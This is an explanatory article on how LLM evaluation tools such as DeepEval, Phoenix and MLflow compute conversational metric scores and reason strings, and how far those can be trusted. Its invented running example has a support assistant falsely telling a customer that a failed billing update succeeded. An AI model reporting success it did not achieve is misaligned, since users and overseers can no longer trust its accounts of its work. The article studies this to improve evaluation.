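# Judge-based conversational metrics in LLM evaluation tools: what a score and its reason string do and do not tell you

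## What a conversational metric takes in and gives back

A conversational metric is an automated check on a conversation between a person and an AI assistant. Developers use evaluation software to run these checks on real or simulated conversations and find out how well their assistant performs. The software sends the stored conversation to a large language model (LLM), called the judge, with a written question, such as whether the assistant did everything the user asked for. It then turns the judge's answer into a structured result: usually a number, often a label such as "complete" or "incomplete", and a sentence or two of explanation.

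DeepEval, Phoenix and MLflow are three such tools. DeepEval is an open-source library for testing applications built on LLMs. Phoenix comes from Arize, and MLflow is an open-source platform for machine learning projects that Databricks also offers to its customers. Judge-based evaluation is common. DeepEval's *Introduction to LLM Evaluation Metrics* reports more than 20 million evaluations a day with the tool, and almost all of the tool's ready-made metrics rely on a judge.

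Some checks need only a few lines of code and no model, such as whether a reply contains a link or matches a required format. Arize recommends judges for qualities such as relevance, where people can disagree about what counts as correct. Having people read the conversations does not scale, as MLflow's developers point out. A developer also cannot write the right replies in advance and compare against them, because each user message depends on what the assistant has just said. DeepEval's *Multi-Turn Evaluation* gives this difficulty as a main difference between testing conversations and testing single answers.

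The same dependence explains how a conversation can fail even when each reply looks fine on its own. A support assistant that asks for a customer's name is behaving normally, unless the customer gave it four messages earlier. In an example from DeepEval's *Multi-Turn Evaluation Metrics*, an assistant suggests peanut butter brownies for dessert to a user who opened the conversation by mentioning a peanut allergy. A conversation can also fail because the assistant handles only half of a request and moves on, even if nothing in the transcript is rude or untrue.

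### The running example

The following invented conversation serves as the example throughout. It has six turns, where a turn is one message from either side.

A customer asks an online shop's assistant to reset their password and change their billing address to 14 Alder Road. The assistant runs the password function, which works, and replies at turn 2 that it has reset the password. The customer thanks it and asks about the address. At turn 4 the assistant asks for the new address, and the customer repeats it. The assistant runs the billing function, which returns an error and changes nothing, but at turn 6 it replies that the billing address is now up to date.

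Developers refer to functions like these as tools, and the tool record is the log of each call and its result. Here it contains one success and one failure.

The conversation has three defects:

- Forgotten information: at turn 4 the assistant asks for an address it already has.
- A false claim of success: at turn 6 it reports an update that did not happen.
- An unfinished request: the account still carries the old address.

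The failed billing call led to both the false claim and the unfinished request, but they are separate faults. If the assistant had reported the error, it would have made no false claim, but the address would still be wrong. The three replies are a confirmation, a polite question and another confirmation, and a reader who saw only one of them would find nothing wrong with it.

Arize's *Completeness* and DeepEval's *Conversation Completeness* both use this same pair of requests to illustrate an incomplete conversation. In their versions, the assistant resets the password but doesn't complete the billing request. The invented version is harder to judge because the assistant claims to have finished.

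### From transcript to prompt

Each tool requires the conversation in its own format. DeepEval stores it as a `ConversationalTestCase` with a list of `Turn` objects. According to DeepEval's *Multi-Turn Test Case*, every turn has a `role` (user or assistant) and `content` (the text), and it can also include `tools_called` for tool calls and `retrieval_context` for documents the assistant looked up. The running example becomes six such objects, with the failed billing call attached to the sixth. Phoenix's completeness check takes one block of text, `conversation`, and developers write a short mapping that turns their stored data into that text.

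MLflow starts from traces. A trace is the log of one exchange, which includes a user message and everything the application did to answer it. MLflow's *Evaluate Conversations* describes how developers tag every trace with a session ID and MLflow groups the traces that share an ID. The six turns of the example make three traces.

The tool then writes the judge's prompt. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* lists the usual parts: an instruction, the evaluation criterion, and the material to be judged. In MLflow, a developer who builds a custom judge writes the instruction and marks where the tool should insert the conversation. Phoenix's documentation has a short template with the conversation, the question "Did the assistant complete every active user intention?", and two permitted answers. For the running example, the judge would receive the six turns, that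 question, and the choice between `complete` and `incomplete`.

Some metrics call the judge more than once. DeepEval's completeness metric first has the judge list what the user wanted, which here should be the password reset and the address change, and then has it decide whether the assistant satisfied each item. A mistake in the list affects every later step. If the judge merges the two items into "update my account", it then checks whether the assistant did that, instead of checking the password reset and the address change separately.

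### The record that comes back

The three tools return much the same information under different names. The table follows the field descriptions in DeepEval's introduction to metrics, Arize's *Evals* (for Phoenix), and MLflow's source code.

| What the field holds | DeepEval | Phoenix | MLflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | `score`, from 0 to 1 | `score`, which can be empty | `value` |
| Label | none in a metric; a separate classifier assigns labels | `label` | `value` |
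| Reason string | `reason` | `explanation` | `rationale` |
| Pass or fail | `is_successful()`, which compares `score` with `threshold` | no field of its own; `direction` tells whether high scores are good | "yes" or "no" in `value`, for the built-in conversation checks |

If a judge with the full tool record assesses the running example correctly, Phoenix returns a record with the name `completeness`, the label `incomplete`, the score 0.0 and an explanation that includes a list of the user's intentions. MLflow has a single `value` field, which can hold a number, a word or a true/false answer. So when MLflow runs a Phoenix evaluator, it puts the label in `value` and the score in a metadata field, as an example from Databricks shows. Anyone who combines results from several tools has to check whether they are reading the label or the score.

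DeepEval passes a conversation when its score is at least the pass threshold, which is 0.5 by default. In the simpler version of the example, the assistant resets the password but ignores the address. One of two requests is satisfied, so DeepEval scores the conversation 0.5 and passes it. Phoenix labels the same conversation `incomplete` and scores it zero. Neither result is an error, because the tools apply different rules to the same finding, but a developer who looked only at pass or fail would get opposite impressions from the two tools.

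An evaluation can itself fail, for instance when the judge's provider is unavailable. MLflow has an `error` field for this. When Phoenix evaluates a table of conversations, it leaves the score of a failed evaluation empty and writes the error details in a separate column. A script that replaces empty scores with zeros will report failures that no judge found.

MLflow attaches the result for a whole conversation to the first trace of the session, so that the result stays in place if the conversation continues later. The result's location therefore doesn't show where the conversation went wrong. In the running example, the verdict would be attached to the successful password reset, two exchanges before the update that failed.

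### Judging the whole conversation or each reply

A judge can read the whole conversation once and give one verdict. DeepEval's `ConversationalGEval`, a metric for which developers write their own criterion, works this way. According to DeepEval's *G-Eval*, it returns a single score and reason and does not score turns individually. Alternatively, the tool can show the judge one reply at a time, along with the turns before it, and then combine the verdicts.

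DeepEval's *Turn Relevancy* describes a reply-by-reply metric. For each assistant turn, the tool takes a window of recent turns, ten by default, and asks the judge whether the last reply in the window is relevant to what precedes it. The judge makes three of these decisions for the running example. Two reasonable judges could differ on turn 4, because its question about the address is clearly on topic, but under DeepEval's guidance a reply that ignores context from several turns back is irrelevant.

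MLflow's `KnowledgeRetention` tests directly for forgetting. Its source code shows that the judge receives the first exchange, then the first two, then all three, and each time assesses whether the latest reply is consistent with what the user said earlier. A single "no" makes the result for the session "no". The rationale lists every exchange with a tick or a cross, so if the judge flagged the repeated question in the example, a cross would appear beside the second exchange and a developer could go straight to it.

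To catch a request for information the customer has already given, the judge must be able to read the turn where they gave it. `KnowledgeRetention` always starts from the beginning of the session. If a judge reads only a ten-turn window and the assistant asks for an address at turn 30, the judge can't tell that the customer already gave it at turn 5. Developers can widen the window, but this makes the prompts longer.

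For the unfinished request, however, a verdict on the whole conversation works better than verdicts on individual replies. At turn 2 the assistant has not changed the address, but this is not yet a fault, because it may still do so. The omission becomes a defect only if the conversation ends without the change, so no single reply contains it. With a single verdict, though, the developer depends on the reason string to learn where things went wrong.

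### What the judge can and cannot see

The dialogue does not show that the update failed. If the billing function had worked and the six messages had been the same, a judge that receives only the messages would have gotten an identical prompt. No model, however capable, could tell the two cases apart from that prompt, so a verdict that is right about one would be wrong about the other. Of the three defects in the running example, such a judge can establish only the repeated question.

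Arize therefore asks developers to include tool calls and their results in the text that Phoenix's completeness check receives. Without them, the judge relies on the visible dialogue. Arize tested this check on 45 synthetic conversations, using an answer key that follows the same rule. If the assistant claims an action and the conversation contains no matching tool record, the correct label is `complete`. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 agreed with the key on all 45. If the developer had left the tool record out of the running example, a judge following this rule would label it `complete`, with a score of 1.0. That label would be correct by the test's standard, even though the customer's bills would still go to the old address.

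A judge that is given the record may still use it poorly. On the same 45 conversations, GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, disagreed with the key seven times. It marked as `complete` one conversation in which the assistant claimed an action it had not taken, and another in which it did only part of the tool work. The test is too small to give error rates for particular kinds of failure, but it shows that the choice of judge matters even when every judge gets the same prompt.

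Many metrics do not require tool records. DeepEval's completeness metric requires only the role and text of each turn, and a table in DeepEval's guide to multi-turn evaluation lists only two metrics that require `tools_called`, one for tool use and one for whether the assistant reached the user's goal. In `ConversationalGEval`, the developer chooses which fields the judge receives. DeepEval advises leaving out tool calls when the criterion does not concern them, because irrelevant material makes the scores worse. This is sensible for a criterion about tone, but a developer who applies the advice literally to "the assistant solved the user's problem", which never mentions tools, could remove the one piece of evidence that shows whether the problem was solved.

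MLflow's built-in check on tool-call efficiency turns on an option that adds tool calls to the conversation, but its checks on safety, role adherence and written guidelines do not. The efficiency check looks for redundant or badly chosen calls, so it is not designed to catch the false claim at turn 6 either. MLflow also does not let developers include both the whole conversation and the raw trace in a custom judge's prompt.

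The result of a tool call matters as much as the call. The sample code for recording a conversation in DeepEval's guide to multi-turn evaluation copies each tool call's name and description but omits its output. In the running example, that code would record that the assistant ran the billing function at turn 6 but omit the error. A judge could easily take this as support for the claim that the address was up to date, which would make the record more misleading than no record at all. The example on DeepEval's test cases page does include the output, a field confirming that a cancellation went through.

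DeepEval also has a feature that handles missing evidence more strictly than Phoenix's fallback. Developers can list things the assistant must or must not do in a conversation, and the tool checks each one. When a condition concerns an action and the evidence for it is missing, the evaluation ends in an error. In the running example, a developer might require that the billing function return success before the assistant confirms the change. Without the tool record, that check would return no verdict, and the developer would know to find the log.

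## How the score is computed

DeepEval computes a score in one of three ways. The judge can rate the whole conversation with one number, the tool can count how many smaller checks the conversation passed, or the developer can decide in advance how many points each outcome earns. All three methods produce a number between 0 and 1, so you can't tell from the score alone which one was used.

### One rating for the whole conversation

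For `ConversationalGEval`, the developer writes a criterion in plain language, such as "the assistant is honest about what it has done". The judge turns the criterion into a short list of evaluation steps. For the running example, the steps might be to find every claim of a completed action, compare each with the tool record and penalize any mismatch. DeepEval then sends the steps and the conversation to the judge, which returns a rating and a reason. Developers can also write the steps themselves. DeepEval recommends this once the criterion is settled, because a judge that drafts new steps on every run scores less consistently.

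Liu, Iter, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed the method at Microsoft and described it in *G-Eval*. They found two problems when they had models rate news summaries and chatbot replies. The models usually answered in whole numbers, so many texts tied. For some tasks, one number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, came up far more often than the others.

Their remedy uses information that the written rating leaves out. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some providers return the highest of these probabilities along with the text. At the point where the judge writes its rating, they show how much probability the model put on each number. The final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by probability:

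score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the permitted ratings and p(s) is the probability of each. Suppose a judge rating from 0 to 10 puts 60% on 7, 30% on 8 and 10% on 6. Its written answer is 7, but the weighted score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.2, or 0.72 on DeepEval's scale. For another conversation it might put 60% on 7 and 40% on 6, which gives a weighted score of 6.6, although the written answer is still 7.

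Liu and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by people, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached 0.514, against 0.474 for the best earlier method in the comparison. It reached 0.502 without the weighting and 0.500 without the generated steps, so neither accounts for much of the result. The weighting helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. On Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, GPT-4 did better without the weighting, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how tau treats ties.

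Liu and colleagues also tested G-Eval on chatbot replies, where it reached 0.588 with GPT-4, compared with 0.417 for the best earlier method. These results provide little evidence of how well one rating of a whole conversation matches human opinion, because people rated the replies one at a time and the models are now several generations old. They also found that GPT-4 gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher scores than summaries by people, even where human judges preferred the human ones.

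DeepEval calls G-Eval its most versatile kind of metric and recommends it for subjective qualities such as tone, which are hard to define with rules. It reports running more than 10 million G-Eval metrics a day, a figure that seems to include checks on single answers.

### When the weighting applies

DeepEval still uses the weighting, which requires a judge that supplies token probabilities. The project's changelog for the year, DeepEval's *2026* (2026), lists repairs to the calculation as late as November. The changelog is less clear about judges that do not supply the probabilities. An April entry describes a change that lets metrics detect such judges and avoid unexpected errors, which suggests a fallback. However, a July entry records a new warning in the documentation that models of the GPT-5 family without token probabilities cannot serve as judges for `ConversationalGEval` at all.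 If the evaluation does run without the probabilities, the score is presumably the rating the judge wrote down, which DeepEval already returns when none of the tokens it gets back is a usable rating.

Developers who connect their own judge model can lose the weighting without noticing. DeepEval's *Using Custom LLMs for Evaluation* gives six rules for connecting a model, none of which mentions token probabilities. According to its changelog, DeepEval added instructions in June for a further method that turns the weighting on. Developers who keep the default judge, `gpt-5.4`, also have reason to check, given the warning about its model family. If nearly all the scores are exact tenths, such as 0.6 and 0.7, the tool is probably reporting unweighted ratings.

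Kiln, another evaluation tool, handles this more openly. Its source code requests the ten most likely tokens, keeps the ones that are valid ratings and divides by their combined probability:

score = (sum of p(s) × s over the valid ratings) / (sum of p(s) over the valid ratings)

Without the division, any probability that fell on tokens other than ratings would lower the score. If the judge returns no probabilities, Kiln stops with an error. Developers who want plain ratings have to select a separate mode, LLM as Judge, so they know which calculation they are getting.

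Other tools use the name G-Eval for their own versions. According to Comet's documentation, its evaluation tool Opik requests the 20 most likely tokens and averages ratings from 0 to 10. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists the weighting as an optional part of G-Eval. Two teams that report a "G-Eval score" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

If a judge doesn't expose token probabilities, a tool can still compute an average by asking it for a score several times. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities in 2023, so Liu and colleagues requested each rating 20 times and used the frequency of each score to estimate its probability. Thelwall and Yang, who study ChatGPT's quality scores for journal articles, also report that averaging several scores improves the results. The drawback is the cost of the extra calls.

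The score also depends on the tool's version. Until August 2026, DeepEval could read the probabilities from the wrong place if the same number appeared in both the judge's reasoning and its final answer. Until November, it mishandled ratings that a model writes as more than one token. A 10 can come out as "1" followed by "0", and code that reads only the first token can treat it as a 1. After either fix, the same reply from the same judge could yield a different score, so it makes sense to store the tool's version with each result.

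### A share of smaller verdicts

DeepEval's conversation completeness metric never asks the judge for a rating. In its default mode the tool counts the judge's verdicts on the individual requests, which DeepEval calls intentions, and divides:

completeness = satisfied requests / all requests

In the running example, the customer made two requests and the assistant fulfilled one, so a correct judge produces 1/2 = 0.5. That score just meets DeepEval's default threshold, so the conversation passes even though the customer's address is still wrong and the assistant has said otherwise. A judge that reads only the messages may well treat the claim at turn 6 as true, count both requests as fulfilled and produce 1.0, which also passes.

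The running example would fail if the judge combined the two requests into one and found it unmet, because the score would be 0/1 = 0. This became less likely in February 2026, when DeepEval changed the prompt so that judges separate several tasks in one message instead of summarizing them as a single intention. Separating the requests describes the example more accurately, and it could also change the result from a fail to a pass.

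DeepEval argues that completeness shows how many of the user's needs the assistant met, and suggests it as a proxy for user satisfaction. It contrasts the metric with goal accuracy, which concerns one overarching task, because an assistant can reach the main goal and still neglect smaller requests. The fraction is easier to interpret than an overall rating because a developer can look at the list of requests and see which ones the judge marked as unmet. But every request counts the same, so an unanswered question about opening hours lowers the score as much as an address change that was never made.

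Several other metrics count assistant replies instead of requests:

turn relevancy = relevant replies / all assistant replies

knowledge retention = replies that show no forgetting / all assistant replies

The assistant replies three times in the running example. If the judge flags the repeated question about the address as forgetting, knowledge retention is 2/3, or about 0.67. Turn relevancy is also 0.67 if the judge labels that question irrelevant, and 1.0 if it labels it relevant. All of these scores pass with a threshold of 0.5.

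If k of n replies are faulty, the score is (n − k)/n. With a threshold of 0.5, a conversation fails only when more than half of the replies are faulty, so an assistant that replies ten times can forget something in five of them and still pass. For a given number of faulty replies, the score rises with the length of the conversation. In DeepEval's peanut allergy example, the assistant replies twice and forgets the allergy once, which gives 0.5. If the same suggestion of peanut butter brownies were the only fault in a conversation with 20 replies, the score would be 0.95, though the danger to the user would be the same.

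The average also doesn't show where the faults occurred or how serious they were. A redundant question and a dangerous recommendation each count as one bad reply. Five bad replies scattered over a conversation give the same score as five in a row at the end, although the second pattern suggests the assistant lost track of the conversation and never recovered.

Other tools combine verdicts differently. MLflow's `KnowledgeRetention` requires every reply to pass, so it fails the running example. Opik has a metric of the same name that, according to Comet, measures how well the last assistant message preserves what the user said earlier. In that message, the assistant says the address is up to date. This is false, but the assistant hasn't forgotten anything, so a judge could reasonably give it full marks. The three tools' knowledge retention checks could therefore return a pass at 0.67, a fail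 and a perfect score for the same conversation.

Comet's metric for repetitive, degenerate replies uses the score of the worst reply instead of the average. Similarly, DeepEval's tool-use score is the lower of two component scores, one for choosing the right tools and one for giving them the right arguments. If an assistant scores 1.0 for its choices and 0.4 for its arguments, the result is 0.4, where an average would be 0.7. For goal accuracy, however, DeepEval averages the scores for reaching the goal and for the quality of the plan. An assistant that plans perfectly but doesn't achieve any of the goal could score (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and pass.

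A ratio also needs a rule for conversations with nothing to count, such as those in which the user never states a fact for the assistant to remember. DeepEval used to give these conversations a knowledge retention score of 0 while reporting in the reason string that the assistant had retained everything. Since May 2026 it has given them 1.0, which is more sensible. But when a team averages the metric over many short conversations, some of the perfect scores come from ones in which the user stated no facts.

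### Points fixed in advance

Developers who want more control can write the scoring rules themselves. DeepEval's *Conversational DAG* describes a metric that works as a decision graph, a chart of questions in which no path leads back to an earlier question. The judge answers one question at a time, choosing from a list of permitted answers. Each answer leads to another question or ends the evaluation with a whole number of points from 0 to 10, and the tool divides the points by ten:

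score = points for the outcome / 10

In DeepEval's example, the graph first checks whether the assistant's replies satisfy the user's questions. A "No" scores 0 and ends the evaluation. After a "Yes", the graph classifies the assistant's behavior as "Rude" (0 points), "Neutral" (5) or "Playful" (10). Phoenix's completeness check also assigns fixed scores, 1 and 0, to its two outcomes.

In a graph for the running example, the first question could be whether the tool record supports every action the assistant says it completed. If the answer is no, the score would be 0. If it is yes, the next question would be how many of the customer's requests the assistant completed: none (0 points), some (5) or all (10). If the developer gives the judge the tool record, the false claim at turn 6 ends the evaluation at the first question with a score of 0.

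The order of the questions can change the score. Suppose the question about the requests came first and an answer of "some" earned 5 points. The evaluation would end with a score of 0.5 before the judge reached the question about false claims. The developer would see a pass despite the fault that question was written to catch.

DeepEval recommends graphs for criteria with clear rules, such as failing a conversation immediately if the user's problem remains unsolved. It argues that a single overall rating can blur separate qualities. For example, an assistant that solves the problem rudely might get a middling score that shows neither the solution nor the rudeness. A graph can put the solution and the tone on separate branches, but it takes the developer more work and often requires more calls to the judge.

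DeepEval describes these graphs as deterministic, but only the step from an outcome to its points is. The judge still chooses the outcome, as DeepEval acknowledges in its documentation when comparing the graphs with `ConversationalGEval`. If the judge gives inconsistent answers, a single change from "Rude" to "Neutral" can move the score from 0 to 0.5.

A branch can also end in another metric, whose score then becomes the score of the graph. This lets a developer check a hard requirement first and then have `ConversationalGEval` rate politeness. Two conversations under the same metric name may therefore have scores from different calculations, one with fixed points and the other with a weighted rating. Until November 2026, when a graph contained a `ConversationalGEval` metric, DeepEval also silently dropped some of that metric's settings, including the rubric and strict mode.

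### Thresholds, bands and strict mode

Developers can change DeepEval's default threshold, or set it to `None` and receive only the score. The examples in DeepEval's guide to multi-turn metrics use 0.7 for the built-in metrics. At that threshold, the running example fails completeness with a score of 0.5. A conversation with two of three requests satisfied also fails, at about 0.67, while one with three of four satisfied passes at 0.75. At any threshold below 1, an assistant can leave a request unsatisfied and still pass if the user makes enough requests.

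The threshold matters even more when the results go to another tool. According to Databricks' *DeepEval scorers*, when MLflow runs a DeepEval metric, the main field contains "yes" or "no" depending on the threshold, and the score moves to the metadata. With a threshold of 0.5, the running example's completeness result would appear in MLflow as "yes".

In strict mode, completeness and `ConversationalGEval` score 1 for a perfect result and 0 otherwise, and the threshold rises to 1. The running example would therefore score 0 if the judge detects the failed address change, but it would still score 1 if the judge accepts the assistant's claim, because strict mode changes how the tool treats the verdicts and adds no evidence. For decision graphs, the documentation describes only the higher threshold, so a "Neutral" outcome would keep its 0.5 and fail.

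For `ConversationalGEval`, developers can also attach a rubric that describes what different ratings mean. The rubric divides the scale from 0 to 10 into bands that must not overlap. DeepEval's example for professionalism has four:

| Rating | Description |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Rude or dismissive in at least one turn |
| 3–6 | Mostly professional, with occasional lapses |
| 7–9 | Professional throughout, with minor informality |
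| 10 | Flawless in every turn |

DeepEval suggests rubrics to stop judges from clustering their ratings in the middle. Rubrics also give the judge and the developer a shared description of what, say, an 8 means. But the default threshold falls inside the second band. If the judge considers two conversations mostly professional with occasional lapses, and rates one 4 and the other 5, the first fails and the second passes, even though the rubric describes both ratings the same way. A developer who uses bands should set the threshold at the edge of one, here at 0.3 or 0.7.

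Until November 2026, DeepEval ignored the rubric when it checked whether it had already scored a conversation, so it could return the old score after a developer changed the rubric.

### Three routes to 0.5

The same score can result from each of the three constructions, and an overall rating can reach it in more than one way:

| What happened | Calculation |
|---|---|
| The assistant satisfied one of two requests | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |
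| The judge chose "Neutral", worth 5 points | 5 / 10 = 0.5 |
| The judge put all its probability on a rating of 5 | (1.0 × 5) / 10 = 0.5 |
| The judge put half its probability on 2 and half on 8 | (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8) / 10 = 0.5 |

The completeness score is the proportion of requests that the judge counts as satisfied, so it changes if the assistant satisfies another request or the judge counts the requests differently. For tone, the developer decides how many points "Neutral" gets. If the developer had assigned it 7 points, every neutral conversation would score 0.7, even though the conversations and the judge's answers were the same.

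A score of 5 can come from a judge that puts all its probability on 5, or from one that splits it evenly between 2 and 8 and gives 5 none. Under the rubric for professionalism, the second judge has split its probability between "rude in at least one turn" and "professional throughout", but the average lands in the band for occasional lapses. A person should probably read that conversation, because the split may come from an ambiguous criterion or a remark that could be a joke or an insult, but the developer can't pick it out from the score. If the same judge returned plain ratings, repeated runs might give 2 on some occasions and 8 on others, and the conversation would fail or pass accordingly.

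For these reasons, it is a mistake to rank scores from different metrics. Suppose the running example scores 0.5 for completeness and 0.67 for knowledge retention. On a dashboard that sorts metrics from worst to best, the assistant would appear worse at finishing tasks than at remembering what customers say. If the customer then says thanks and the assistant says goodbye, knowledge retention rises to 3/4, or 0.75, because the extra reply contains no forgetting, while completeness stays at 0.5. The gap between the scores grows even though the assistant is no better at remembering.

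Comparisons within one metric are safer if the judge, settings and tool version stay the same, but the score still doesn't show how many requests it covers. An assistant that satisfies one of two requests gets the same 0.5 as one that satisfies four of eight, although the second leaves four requests unmet instead of one. Similarly, an average over many conversations doesn't show how the scores are spread. Ten conversations that each score 0.5 for completeness have the same average as a set of five perfect conversations and five complete failures. At the default threshold, all ten conversations in the first set pass, while half of those in the second fail.

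## What the reason string is and what it can support

A developer can't tell from a score of 0.5 what went wrong, so they usually read the reason string next. It looks like the judge's account of how it reached the score, but whether it can be one depends partly on when the judge wrote it.

### Before the score, after it or in a separate call

A language model generates each token based on the text so far and can't go back to change earlier tokens. If a judge writes its score first, the reason that follows cannot have influenced the score. After writing a 3, for example, the judge produces a reason that fits a 3. The score can depend on the written reason only if the reason comes first.

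A tool can also compute the score first, then make a separate call that gives a model the result and prompts it to write an explanation. This model can be different from the one that judged the conversation, and it may receive only a list of verdicts.

The order also affects probability-weighted scores. Let x be the prompt with the conversation, s the score and r the reason, and read p(s | x) as the probability of s given x. The judge then works from different probabilities:

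score first: p(s | x), then p(r | x, s)

reason first: p(r | x), then p(s | x, r)

Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of detecting the failed billing call in the running example and rating the conversation 2, and a 30% chance of accepting the assistant's account and rating it 9. If the judge writes the score first, the score probabilities in a single reply can reflect both outcomes, giving a weighted rating of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1. If it writes the reason first, the reason already follows one version of events, so almost all the probability falls on either 2 or 9. The rating then looks certain, and a developer would need several runs to discover the split.

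### What the tools ask for

DeepEval's completeness metric produces the reason last, because the score doesn't exist until the tool has counted the verdicts. In the metric's hybrid mode, a model called Jev, which answers yes/no questions, decides whether the assistant satisfied each request. An LLM then writes the reason, so it is explaining decisions that another model made. DeepEval describes the reason as unchanged from the default mode, which suggests that the default mode also uses a separate call to write it.

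Such a reason is at best a good summary of the verdicts. If the judge wrongly counted the address change as done, a model asked to explain the resulting 1.0 will probably write that the assistant met both requests. The score and the reason can also contradict each other. For example, DeepEval's knowledge retention metric gave 0 to conversations in which, according to the reason string, the assistant had retained everything.

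DeepEval's guide doesn't specify whether the judge in `ConversationalGEval` writes the score or the reason first. Developers who need a particular order can replace the default prompt with their own. The evaluation steps come before the score, but they describe how to judge any conversation under the criterion, so they don't explain the score a particular conversation received. Liu and colleagues asked the judge only for a score in the original G-Eval prompt, so the reason is a later addition to the method.

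Phoenix has the judge return a label and, by default, an explanation. Its sample results show the label first, but that may not be the order in which the judge wrote them. For judging written text, Arize recommends asking for the explanation before the label. OpenEvals, an open-source package of ready-made evaluators, returns the reason in a field named `comment`. Its sample judgments and its example of a custom output format both put the reasoning before the score, but its guide doesn't specify the default format.

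AWS publishes the prompts that its evaluation service sends to judges. One prompt requires a `reasoning` field before the answer and describes it as the steps that lead to the answer. The prompt in AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier* also puts `reasoning` first but describes it as a justification of the answer, which the judge hasn't given yet. The prompt in AWS's *Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet* requires an explanation before the answer. Microsoft's *RelevanceTruthAndCompletenessEvaluator.cs* puts the score before its reasoning.

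DeepEval, Phoenix and OpenEvals all let developers turn reasons off to save money. This doesn't change the score if a separate call generates the reason afterward. But if the judge writes the reason before the score, turning reasons off changes the context it uses to produce the score, so results from before and after the switch are not comparable.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so even a reply that begins with the score may follow a long deliberation. According to Arize's *Evidence-Based Prompting Strategies for LLM-as-a-Judge*, OpenAI does not make the chain of thought accessible, while Anthropic offers an option to view it. Such a judge writes the reason string after this deliberation, and a developer who sees only the string can't compare it with the chain of thought.

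### Plausible and faithful reasons

A reason is plausible if it sounds right to the reader and faithful if it names what produced the score. It can be either without the other, and neither guarantees that it is true about the conversation. For example, a judge might give the running example a low score because the replies are short, but cite the repeated question about the address. That reason is unfaithful, even though the question was repeated. Another judge might lower the score because it misread the tool record as showing that the password reset failed. If it cites the failed reset, its reason is faithful but wrong about the conversation.

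Writing the reason before the score lets the reason shape the score but doesn't guarantee that it will. A model processes the whole conversation before it writes its first word, and by then it may already lean strongly toward one score. Its written reasoning can result from that leaning instead of causing it.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) traces this concern to research on models that answer questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models often relied on hidden cues in a prompt without mentioning them in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that reasoning models rarely acknowledged hints that had clearly influenced their answers. Tapwal and colleagues then looked for the same fault in judges.

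### A test with irrelevant labels

Nobody can list everything that influences a judge, so Tapwal and colleagues did not try to measure faithfulness directly. They changed something that should not matter and checked whether the verdict or the explanation changed with it. For a reliable judge, an irrelevant cue should make no difference:

p(verdict | texts, cue) = p(verdict | texts)

Any measured property of the explanation should also stay the same on average. Tapwal and colleagues consider this necessary, but not sufficient, for an explanation to be trustworthy.

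In most of the experiments, the judge compared two summaries of one document, both written by the same language model with the same content in different words. Two people checked 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, respectively. The judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Each judged 1,000 pairs under several conditions: without labels, with labels attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older software, with those labels swapped, and with official-looking badges that carried no information. In a further condition, the judge first saw the swapped labels and then the correction.

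Tapwal and colleagues also compared three ways of prompting the judge. The direct prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. A second prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the evidence-first method, the judge wrote notes with quotations before giving any verdict, then scored each summary using only those notes, which it could not change.

The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1, out of 1,000 pairs, without labels and then with them.

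| Judge | Direct | With criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 → 1,000 | 97 → 680 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 → 860 | 110 → 660 | 37 → 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 | 93 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 → 750 | 168 → 867 | 58 → 68 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 | 50 → 51 |

With the direct prompt, the judges never called a tie, although they could have. With the criteria, they called ties in 71% to 84% of the unlabelled pairs, but most of those ties disappeared once labels were present. With the evidence-first method, they called ties in at least 82% of the pairs, with or without labels. When they saw swapped labels and then the correction, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases with the direct prompt, 76% to 82% with the criteria and 5% to 22% with the evidence-first method.

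The explanations changed too, even where the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues used a text-similarity model to check whether each explanation's wording leaned toward the description of the favored label. The share that did was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and at most 0.10 for the other three judges. They also padded one summary with redundant text. Under the direct prompt, this moved 4% to 11% of verdicts toward the padded summary, and 30% to 55% of explanations used language that matched the padding, such as praise for detail. The criteria raised that share to 48% to 70%, and the evidence-first method lowered it to 15% to 26%. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had similar effects.

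So an irrelevant cue can affect a judge's verdict even when the judge's stated reason is about quality. But some of the figures are hard to interpret. When Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels, the judges using the direct prompt still preferred summary 1 in 750 to 1,000 of the pairs. If they had simply favored whichever summary appeared to come from a language model, they would have switched to summary 2. The paper's results section describes this as almost no influence from the labels, while its appendix describes it as a strong influence. The safest reading is that the presence of labels changed the verdicts, but the experiment doesn't show why.

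The figure for how much the explanations changed is also puzzling. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). Under their formula, unrelated texts are 0.5 apart, so 0.75 would put the two explanations halfway between unrelated and opposite, which is unlikely for two comments on the same pair of summaries. Elsewhere the distances are 0.28 or less. The larger numbers may be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, another measure they define.

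The results also come from single runs, without error margins, in which judges far smaller than DeepEval's default, `gpt-5.4`, evaluated summaries instead of conversations. The evidence-first method succeeded partly because it often led to a tie, which was usually the right answer here. The experiment doesn't show how well the method detects a real difference. For conversational metrics, the study is best taken as a reason to test one's own judge.

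### What a reader can check

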